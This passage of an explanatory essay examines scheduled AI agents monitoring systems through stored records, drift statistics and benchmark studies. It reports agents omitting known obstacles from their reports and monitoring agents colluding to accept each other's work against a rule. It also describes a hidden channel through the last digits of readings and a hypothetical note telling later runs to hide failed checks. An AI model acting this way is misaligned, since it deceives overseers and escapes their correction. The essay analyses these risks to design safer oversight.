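3. The model asks to run a command, such as one that prints the backup log. The software runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and the model reads the conversation and asks for the next command. These requests are known as tool calls.
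4. A second model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need the owner's approval.
5. The agent posts its report, and the session ends. If the agent has changed any files, it saves them on a separate branch, a parallel version of the repository, for someone to review.

During the run, the conversation serves as the agent's memory. An odd line the agent read at 6:09 is still there at 6:20. The run doesn't change the language model, so the next morning's session begins with the same model and prompt but without the conversation.

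### What the next run starts with

| | Does the next run have it? |
|---|---|
| The saved prompt, the choice of model and the network rules | Yes, unless the owner changes them |
| Tools installed by the owner's setup script | Yes, from a saved copy |
| The main branch of the repository | Yes, as it stands that morning |
| Files the last run saved on its own branch | Not among its starting files, until someone merges them |
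| Chat messages and tickets the last run wrote | Only if the agent looks them up |
| The last run's conversation | No, though the owner can open it |

An owner who tries to add memory could run into the problem in the fourth row. Suppose the shop's prompt ends with "save today's measurements in notes.txt". The agent writes the file and pushes it to its own branch. The next run starts from the main branch, which has no notes.txt, so the agent writes a new one. Unless the prompt names the right branch or somebody merges the files, the shop could collect a year of separate files that each cover one day.

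The old conversations are also harder for the agent to reach than for the owner. The owner can type a command to ask why a run did nothing that morning, and Claude will read the run's log and explain. The runs themselves take place in cloud sessions, where that command isn't available.

Some runs can carry information over from earlier ones. Within what Anthropic calls a project, a run can continue an existing conversation, which makes it more like a standing process. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Code Desktop*, tasks that run on the owner's own computer start a new session each time by default, but they work on the folder as it stands, including uncommitted changes. A notes file would therefore still be there the next day, unless the owner chooses to give each run its own isolated copy.

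### History that nobody supplied

Suppose the shop's backup starts at 1:00 and normally takes 120 minutes, but each backup takes a minute longer than the last because the data is growing. For about 180 mornings, the agent will correctly report that the backup finished by 6:00. Unlike a fixed threshold, a language model has some general knowledge of how long backups take, so it might remark that four hours is a lot for a small shop. But it can't tell what is normal for this shop unless it looks at earlier backups.

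An AI agent checking a nightly backup could often detect slow drift in how long the backups take. If the log goes back a year, the agent could print all the durations with one command and fit a line through them within seconds. But if the prompt asks only about last night, the agent has no particular reason to look further back.

Each new session has to get the date of the last run from somewhere. Anthropic's suggested uses include a nightly task that sorts the issues opened since the last run and a weekly one that looks for documentation made out of date by code merged since the last run. A prompt to "read the past 24 hours of the error log" avoids the need for that date, but it leaves a gap when a run is missed. If the connection to GitHub, the service that hosts the repository, expires, the task skips its runs until the owner reconnects, and turns itself off after 72 hours. Suppose the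 task runs every morning, the connection expires on Monday evening, and the owner restores it on Thursday afternoon. The task misses three runs, and Friday's run reads only the log since Thursday morning. No run reads the entries from Monday morning to Thursday morning, and Friday's report may not mention the gap.

### Notes that leave out the margin

An agent that leaves notes for the next run will probably write them in words, such as "backup finished in about two hours, well before the deadline". This is more informative than "pass", but it can still hide a shift that the original numbers would show.

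Suppose the nightly backup takes 120 minutes on average, with a standard deviation (σ) of 3 minutes, and then a failing disk adds 8 minutes to every backup. If the agent records exact durations, a 3σ limit is 129 minutes. The average is now 128, so more than a third of nights raise an alarm, and the average wait for the first alarm is less than three nights. If the agent instead rounds to the nearest half hour, it writes "two hours" for anything from 105 to 135 minutes. About 99 in 100 notes still read "two hours" after the shift, so no later run can recover the 8 minutes from them.

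Comparisons in words, such as "similar to yesterday", are worse, because the baseline drifts along with the fault. The note should include the number, its unit and preferably the command that produced it, because another run may measure something slightly different under the same name. If the agent reports the website's average response time one morning and the median the next, the change of method could look like a change in the website.

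### A checker that varies from run to run

An agent that reads a duration by running a command gets the same number every time. The model's variation from run to run matters when it has to judge something, such as how worrying the night's error log looks.

Tests of NSync, an AI system that copies live settings into configuration files, give some evidence of how much an agent's results vary between runs. The general-purpose agent in those tests solved 49% of cases on a single attempt and 71% in at least one of three attempts. That 71% is between the 49% expected if every attempt gave the same result and the 87% (1 − 0.51³) expected if all cases were equally hard and the attempts were independent. So some failures were bad luck on one run, and others would probably recur on every run.

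Inconsistent ratings make a trend harder to detect. Suppose the agent rates each night's error log from 0 to 100. The logs vary from night to night, so even a perfectly consistent reader's ratings would have a standard deviation (σ) of 5 points. The agent's ratings of the same log also vary, with a σ of 8.7. These two sources of variation are independent, so their variances add, and the agent's nightly ratings have a total σ of √(5² + 8.7²), or about 10 points. A fault that makes the logs 5 points worse is a 1σ shift for the consistent reader but only 0.5σ for the agent.

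The owner can reduce the noise by having the model rate each log several times in separate sessions and averaging the ratings. The table shows the average number of nights until an alarm after the 5-point shift, with limits reset each time to keep false alarms equally rare.

| Ratings averaged per night | Total σ | Size of the shift | Single 3σ threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
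| 3 | 7.1 | 0.71σ | 91 | 19 |
| 9 | 5.8 | 0.87σ | 61 | 13 |
| Perfectly consistent reader | 5 | 1σ | 44 | 10 |

A noisy agent with a running total is therefore slightly faster than a perfectly consistent one without memory (38 nights against 44). If the owner keeps the limits at 15 points either side of the baseline, which suited the consistent agent, the noisy agent will raise a false alarm about once a week.

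These figures depend on the assumed 8.7 points, which will differ between models, prompts and kinds of log. An easy way to measure the actual value is to have the model rate one log 20 times in separate sessions. Averaging won't help if the model always mistakes a harmless warning for a serious one. Replacing the model with a newer one could raise or lower all the ratings at once, which would look like a change in the shop's systems on a CUSUM.

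### Code that erodes one task at a time

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured what happens when AI agents do a series of short jobs on the same program. They wrote 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages, with 196 stages in all. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, and later stages add other programming languages, searches by code structure, and automatic corrections. The agent doesn't know the later stages in advance.

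Each stage starts a new session on a clean machine. The agent gets the new specification and the code from the previous stage, but not the earlier conversation. It never has access to the tests, which check only the program's outward behaviour. This is much like a scheduled task whose only stored record is the repository.

The researchers scored the structure of the code separately from its correctness. One structural score, erosion, uses a standard measure of a function's complexity. This measure counts the separate routes through the function, so it goes up by one with every added "if". Each function gets a weight equal to its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of total weight in functions with complexity above 10.

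Suppose a program has one large function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, which weighs 12 × √100 = 120, and ten small functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines, which weigh 12 each, or 120 in total. Erosion is 50%. The next job adds a feature that needs four new decisions. An agent that puts them in the large function might bring it to a complexity of 16 and 121 lines, which raises its weight to 176 and erosion to 59%. An agent that writes a separate 25-line function with a complexity of 5 adds a weight of 25, and erosion falls to 45%. Both versions can pass the same tests.

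The agents usually did something closer to the first. Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose during 75.5%. The average number of complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 at the first stage to 23.7 at the last. In one eight-stage problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240. It handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the agent never replaced them with one shared function.

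The agents often failed the tests too. The table shows seven of the 15 models.

| Model | Stages where the code passed every test | Stages where it passed the core tests | Average erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 56.1% | 73% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 60.7% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 57.7% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 75% |
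| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 76% |

The core tests cover what the specification explicitly states or shows. The strict figures are low partly because each stage also has to pass all the earlier stages' tests, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. No model got through a whole problem without failing a test. The gap between the second and third columns matters for upkeep because an owner who tested only the main functions would have accepted about two-thirds of GPT-5.5's work, most of which contained some error. Even on the core tests, the pass rate for all models fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Orlanski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which agents built on their own code through 98 milestones and pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

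Erosion fell with each newer OpenAI model in the table but rose slightly with each newer Claude model, so newer models did not always write tidier code. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

Better instructions helped at first. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, average erosion for GPT-5.5 fell from 49% to 21%, though the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. But with most models, the code kept getting worse from stage to stage at much the same rate. Across all agents in the study, erosion rose by about 2.6 percentage points per stage, so a 28-point reduction would be gone after about eleven more stages.

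The researchers applied the same scores to 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 34%, compared with 68% for the agents, and rose over time in 53% of the projects. The agents' code eroded about five times as fast per step, but an agent's step adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a human step is the gap between two sampled commits in an existing project. I therefore trust the difference in average erosion more than the difference in speed.

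The experiment can't show whether the agents' lack of memory caused the erosion, because none of the agents kept its memory between stages. An agent that remembered why it had written the large function might have split it up sooner, or it might have gone on adding to it. Human programmers remember at least some of their earlier work, and more than half of their projects eroded as well.

A check without memory could have found this drift, because erosion is a property of the code as it stands. Computing the score at the last stage would have been enough, just as one comparison with the declared file finds configuration drift. The usual tests miss erosion because they don't measure it. A history adds the rate of erosion and a warning while the large function is still easy to split. The cost of each job is a similar signal. It rose 2.2-fold from the first stage to the last, while the share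 of the code that changed fell from 97% to 30%. Part of that is because the programs got bigger.

The NSync tests compared an agent with and without saved notes, but the notes recorded how to edit a given project, not how its measurements had changed over time. Neither study directly tests periodic against continuous AI maintenance. Such a test would plant the same slow fault in three copies of a system. The first copy would get a fresh agent every day, the second a fresh agent every day with the earlier readings, and the third a single agent that ran continuously. The researchers would count the days until an agent reported the fault in each copy. If the second and third copies took equally long, running the agent continuously would have added nothing beyond the saved readings.

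### Checks that never ran

All of this assumes that the agent carries out its checks, which the shop's agent may fail to do. By default, a cloud task's network rules allow a list of common development sites and block most other addresses, and the same rules apply to every run. If the shop keeps its backup log on its own server, the agent's request for it will fail with an error code every morning until somebody changes the rules.

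The list of past runs wouldn't reveal this. Anthropic warns that a run counts as successful if its session ended without a reported failure, whether or not Claude completed the work. Blocked requests, missing tools and unfinished work appear only in the transcript, which few owners will read every morning. Archiving the session of a successful run also changes the run's label to cancelled.

The owner therefore depends on the agent's own report to learn that the check didn't happen, and agents sometimes leave this out. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026 (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). According to the summary of OpenAI's safety document in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but they were "more likely to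 omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

How much an omission matters depends on whether the obstacle lasts. Suppose the agent mentions a blocked request on only one morning in five, at random. If the request fails every morning, the owner will hear about it after five mornings on average, and the chance of hearing nothing for a month is about one in 800. If the server was unreachable only on the night the backup failed, the owner has a one in five chance of hearing about it. If the agent leaves the obstacle out for the same reason every time, perhaps because the prompt asks for a short report of problems found in the logs, the owner may never find out. A task that posts a message only when it finds a problem is especially easy to misread, because a morning without a message could mean a healthy shop, a blocked request or a run that never started.

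A skipped check also distorts the record for later runs if it is recorded as a normal result. Suppose the shop keeps a CUSUM of backup durations with k = 0.5 and a limit of 5, the backups get slower by 1σ, and half of the checks, at random, fail to run. If the record leaves those nights blank, the total doesn't change until the next real reading, and the alarm takes about 20 nights on average instead of 10. If the record instead shows the usual 120 minutes for each missing night, every skipped check subtracts 0.5 from the total, which cancels the average gain from the real ones, and the alarm takes about seven weeks.

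## Keeping the memory in a stored record

In Lawson's worked example of a CUSUM, the running total was 4.98 after the eleventh reading, and the twelfth took it past the limit of 5. A program that had run from the start would raise the alarm at the twelfth reading, and so would a job that started a minute earlier, had no access to the first eleven readings, and read the total of 4.98 from a file.

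### Why the alarms are the same

Suppose a standing process and a series of nightly jobs both start with a total of zero and use the same baseline, allowance and limit. The standing process keeps its total in working memory. Each job reads the total from a file, adds the night's deviation less the allowance, replaces a negative result with zero, writes the total back and ends. Each new total depends only on the old total and the new reading, so the two totals stay equal every night and both alarms go off on the same night. The agent therefore doesn't need to run continuously, as long as the record carries over from one night to the next.

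*Worst-Case Misidentification Control in Sequential Change Diagnosis using the min-CuSum* (2023) describes the CUSUM as a Markov process, meaning that its future depends on its past only through its present value. A periodic check can therefore continue the CUSUM from the last stored value without the earlier data. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) compares it to the stock in a warehouse, which rises with deliveries, falls with sales and stays at zero when demand exceeds supply.

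The night's reading can itself take a lot of work to produce. Jayakumar and Dey reduce 256 samples from each of 24 sensors to a single score, and their CUSUM adds up the scores. An AI agent could likewise spend an hour on an error log and pass on one number.

The equivalence can break if the file doesn't keep enough digits. Suppose it stores the total as a whole number, and every reading is 0.9σ above the baseline. The exact total would gain 0.4 a night and pass 5 on the thirteenth night, but each nightly job would add 0.4 to the stored zero and round the result back to zero.

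Each reading must also be added to the total exactly once. If an operator copies a server and forgets to turn off the timer on the old one, two jobs will add every reading. This has the same effect as halving the limit, so a healthy bearing would trigger a false alarm about every five weeks instead of every 15 months. The jobs can prevent this by storing the date of the last reading added and skipping any reading with that date.

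### What a standing process can still do

The argument assumes that the standing process and the jobs get the same readings, but a standing process can choose when to take them. A technician who found the bearing at 70 °C would probably check it again in an hour, whereas a nightly job would not run until the next night. Jobs can also adjust their timing if each one is allowed to schedule the next.

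Keeping watch can also be hard for an AI agent. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks, such as watching a simulated website until a share reached a certain price. Some agents could wait only by pausing for a time they chose. They often paused for five to ten seconds or not at all, and each look at the page made their conversation longer and more expensive. Others had a tool that compared the page's text with an earlier copy once a second and called the model only when something new appeared.

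When tasks could last up to 40 minutes, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, now several releases old, completed 69 tasks with the tool and 56 without it. The median cost per task was $0.48 with the tool and $4.65 without. The agent reacted somewhat more slowly with the tool, taking 55 seconds instead of 39. Without it, most failures happened because the agent gave up before the event occurred. A job on a timer avoids this failure because the timer starts the next job regardless.

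The jobs also can't react between readings. If the pump seizes at 2:14 in the morning, a job that runs at midnight won't detect the failure until almost a day later. A cut-out switch that stops the pump at 90 °C would react at once, and it needs no history. An operator can therefore combine a fast, memoryless alarm with slow jobs that read a record, without any agent that does both.

A standing observer may also notice something that nobody thought to record. Andres Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor by connecting slow logins with an odd test error from weeks earlier, although no system had stored the two together. Keeping full logs as well as chosen measurements helps, since a later job can calculate login times from old logs even if nobody was interested in them at the time. It doesn't help with things no sensor picked up, such as a burning smell.

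An AI agent's memory is not a reliable substitute for a stored record, at least in weaker models. Maldaner and colleagues distinguish absolute tasks, such as reporting when a post has 100 likes, from relative ones, such as reporting when it has 100 more than at the start. An agent can do the first from a single screenshot, but the second requires the starting number. Qwen 3.5, a small open model, completed 45–48% of the absolute tasks and 28% of the relative ones. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on the relative tasks. Writing the starting number in a file would remove the difficulty for both models.

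### What the record needs

The running total is enough for one alarm with one baseline, but the record should also hold the readings themselves. A month of "pass" verdicts can miss a shift that 30 temperatures would reveal. If engineers discover that the baseline should have been 54 °C instead of 55 °C, they need the readings to recalculate the total. Recalculating it occasionally also shows whether anybody has altered it.

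The original reference should stay in the record unchanged. When a mechanic fits a new bearing that runs at 52 °C, the engineer should add the new baseline below the old one, with the date and the reason. Overwriting the old value lets the reference shift gradually, which is how a 30-day average missed an intruder's growing traffic.

Operators should also keep records for longer than the slowest threat they want to detect lasts. The BRICKSTORM intrusions outlasted many companies' 90-day logs. Longer records also reveal slower trends. When an engineer fits a line to evenly spaced readings, the uncertainty in its slope shrinks with the number of readings to the power of 1.5, so a record four times as long can reveal a drift eight times as slow. With a σ of 2 °C, the standard error of the slope is 0.008 °C a night after 90 nightly readings and 0.001 °C a night after 360. Plain measurements take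 little storage. Ten years of daily readings of 1,000 quantities, each with its time, take up about 60 MB.

The system under inspection should be able to add readings but not change old ones. If an intruder can edit the file with the running total and sets it to zero every night, the alarm goes off only when a single reading is more than 5.5σ above the baseline. A lasting shift of 1σ would then take about 800 years to detect on average. Blocking changes to old readings doesn't prevent false new ones, which need other defences.

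Accidents can destroy records as well. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer deleted the live database, thinking it was the standby copy. The engineer stopped the deletion a second or two after noticing the mistake, but about 300 GB was already gone, and engineers had wiped the standby earlier. A copy helps only if the same mistake or the same login can't delete it too.

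Some threats show up only over a longer period or in a larger group, so the record needs reviews at several time scales. Each review can be a task that reads its part of the record, reports what it finds and ends.

| Review | What it reads | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly | The night's reading and the running total | A sudden fault, or a lasting shift of 1σ in about ten nights |
| Monthly | The month's readings from every pump | A fault shared by pumps of one make or in one building |
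| Yearly | All the readings and the original reference | A very slow trend, or a series of small approved changes |

Storing the highest value the running total has reached also helps. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* notes that this maximum measures the evidence for a temporary change at some point in the period. A monthly review could use it to find an intruder who was active for a week and then left, even if the total has since fallen back to zero. Each extra review adds false alarms, so the limit for each review has to be somewhat higher.

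The record also needs a marker for checks that did not run. Recording a missed check as a normal result can delay an alarm by weeks. GitLab's daily database backup job failed with an error because the backup tool was too old for the database. The job emailed error messages, but the receiving server rejected them because they lacked the required signature. When engineers went to restore the data, they found no backups. They recovered most of it from a snapshot that a colleague happened to take six hours earlier for another purpose. The site was down for about 18 hours and lost data from roughly 5,000 projects.

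A job that crashes or never starts can't write a marker, so a separate check has to look for missing entries. At GitLab, an hourly check that the newest backup was less than 26 hours old would have been enough to catch the missing backups, without any memory of earlier checks. GitLab later built a public page showing the state of its backups. When it published its account, the newest backup on the page was three days old because engineers had suspended the job while rebuilding the standby databases. A marker giving that reason would stop people from mistaking the gap for a fault.

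Finally, operators should test the whole arrangement by planting a slow fault and timing how long the checks take to find it. SentinelBench is a model for this. In 80 of its 100 tasks, an event happens at a known time, and the benchmark measures how long the agent takes to react. In the other 20 the event never happens, because otherwise an agent that always reported success just before the end would score well.

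For the bearing, an engineer could test the nightly check by copying last year's readings and adding a drift of 0.1 °C a night from a randomly chosen date. Running a year of nightly jobs on the copy would take minutes or hours. The CUSUM that Gan analysed should raise an alarm after about 21 nights. If it takes 60, the cause might be rounding, a baseline that updates itself or skipped readings. The engineer should also run unaltered copies to count false alarms, and keep the planted data out of the real record, where it would distort later baselines. Such a test covers only the faults that somebody thought of planting. It also doesn't test the people who respond to alarms, so the engineer should occasionally send a planted alarm to whoever is on duty and time the reply.

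### An owner for trend alarms

GitLab also asked why nobody had tested the backups regularly, and concluded that no one was responsible because "there was no ownership". A slow trend is especially likely to have no owner, because it doesn't belong to any one night's work. An AI agent that finds a rising total in the file may finish its own task, mention the total in its report and stop.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked single agents and teams of agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose a balance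 between them.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so a good result on one task did not guarantee a good result on another. An AI model that read the transcripts found that teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice.

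The researchers then tried several ways of organising the teams. The table shows each one's average gain over the ordinary team in the share of cases caught, in percentage points. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after adjusting statistically for whether anyone tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
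| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. Most of the lead's benefit disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that it came from more testing, noticing and fixing. The manager's document setting out the safety requirements seems to have worked differently, by making the programmers more cautious. Having both was the most reliable. Reviewing each programmer's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety.

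For upkeep, this suggests assigning each trend alarm to a named person, or to an agent with a defined role, with authority to act outside any one job. The record could list each quantity's owner and a deadline for answering its alarms, and the monthly review could list unanswered alarms. Asking every nightly job to watch for trends would resemble the arrangement in which everyone was responsible.

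The comparison is loose, however, because the teams were building software together over a short period rather than taking turns monitoring something for months. On the news task, testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All five were Claude models, and Srinivasan and colleagues call for tests on others.

### A shared record and collusion

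Keeping a record for AI systems also has a safety drawback. One proposal for controlling very capable AI is to have several systems check each other's answers, and a common objection is that they might cooperate to deceive people. In Section 20.3 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler lists conditions that make such cooperation easier, including small numbers of systems, shared histories and repeated decisions that all of them can observe. He argues that practical designs tend to have the opposite conditions, in particular because it is natural to use the same unchanging system on many problems without giving it memory, which produces "history-blind, single-move decisions".

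A simple game shows why memory matters. Two systems inspect each other's work, and each can expose the other's faults or cover them up. If both cover up, each earns 2 points, and if both expose, each earns 1. If only one exposes the other, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, each system earns more by exposing the other, whatever the other does.

If two systems meet repeatedly and remember what happened, each can cover up for the other until the other exposes it, and then expose the other in every later round. Betrayal then earns 3 points once and 1 point in each later round, while continued covering up earns 2 points in every round. If there is always a chance d of another round, covering up is worth 2/(1 − d) in total and betrayal is worth 3 + d/(1 − d), so covering up is worth more when d is above one half. A system can follow this policy only if it can find out what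 the other did last time, which a shared record of past inspections would make possible.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) provides some experimental evidence that memory keeps collusion going. Two AI agents checked each other's conclusions about code. A rule told them to accept a conclusion only after reading the other's complete work log, but their messages could hold only 200 characters, far less than any log. They were therefore supposed to reject everything, although the reward favoured accepting. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs once both agents had accepted each other's work twice, then resumed each history with one thing changed.

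When the agents learned that the rewards had stopped, the pairs still accepted each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds, depending on the model. Erasing both agents' memories cut this to zero for all three models. Erasing only part of the memory usually did not, and which part mattered varied by model. For GPT-6-Luna, deleting the old chat messages ended the collusion, and deleting the agents' stated reasons for their verdicts cut it to 26%. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, deleting any single part made almost no difference. Cahyono concludes that an overseer should audit and reset the whole record.

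These agents were in an unusual position, because they could not accept anything without breaking the rule. Accepting a summary was fairly reasonable, as Cahyono acknowledges, though it became harder to justify once the rewards had stopped. The study also supports keeping raw data. Cahyono lifted the message limit so that the agents could send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. The agents that had been colluding then accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces.

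*The Memory Curse* (2026) tested AI agents in games where each player gains by letting the others down, and found that longer histories often trapped them in cycles of retaliation. In both studies, the trouble came from memories of what other agents had done, which a list of bearing temperatures doesn't contain.

This suggests answering Drexler's concern by recording only measurements, not messages, verdicts or reasons. That fits his later restatement of the argument, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adds limited channels of communication to the conditions that make collusion harder. But measurements can also carry messages. If the agent itself records the temperature to a tenth of a degree, it could choose the last digit freely, because that digit is mostly noise. Ten possible digits give 3.3 bits a night, or about 150 characters a year. With 1,000 quantities, the total is about 150,000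 characters a year, the length of a short novel. A later agent would have to know the code, but two copies of the same model might well choose the same one.

An ordinary program should take and record the readings, so that the agent can read the record but not add to it. The agent then can't pass information through the record unless it can influence the pump. Explanations, such as why an engineer changed a baseline, can go in a separate file for the owner.

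This drawback is harder to avoid when the system being inspected is another AI. An agent could make small harmful changes over many sessions, and a monitor without memory would miss the pattern. The monitor therefore needs a history of the agent's actions, though it doesn't need to share its past verdicts with the agent. Keeping the two histories separate and using a different model as the monitor would preserve much of what Drexler wants from history-blind systems.

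How much a shared record adds to the risk of collusion depends on how capable the systems are. Drexler discusses a worst case in which very capable systems infer that others like them must exist and collude without ever communicating. If that is possible, withholding memory offers little protection, and sharing a record adds little risk. But Drexler argues that such systems would also infer that they face judges and competitors unlike themselves, and would see collusion as risky or infeasible. The record probably adds the most risk with systems of intermediate capability, which can collude but need a history to do it.

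### Whether the record is an agent under another name

For detection, a year of short jobs and the file they share amount to a standing process, which is why they can raise exactly the same alarms as one. Something also has to keep running in both cases, since a timer must start the jobs and a disk must hold the file.

But Bostrom worried about standing agents because systems with lasting goals have reasons to protect themselves and gather resources, not because they add up numbers for a long time. When the readings are kept in a file, the model's run ends every night and only the list of readings lasts. In later writing, Drexler similarly contrasts agents, whose open-ended goals might lead them to make secret plans, with groups of bounded systems whose plans people can read. The owner can inspect the whole temperature record, replace the model that reads it, or let a person do the job for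 a week. Resetting the running total would delay detecting a 1σ shift by about ten nights at most.

The objection is stronger when the file contains instructions. Suppose a nightly agent can write notes for the next run, and one night it writes "ask for more storage, and don't mention the failed checks until they are fixed". The next agent follows the note and copies it into its own. Each job still ends on time, but the series now has an aim that nobody gave it, and replacing the model might not remove that aim.
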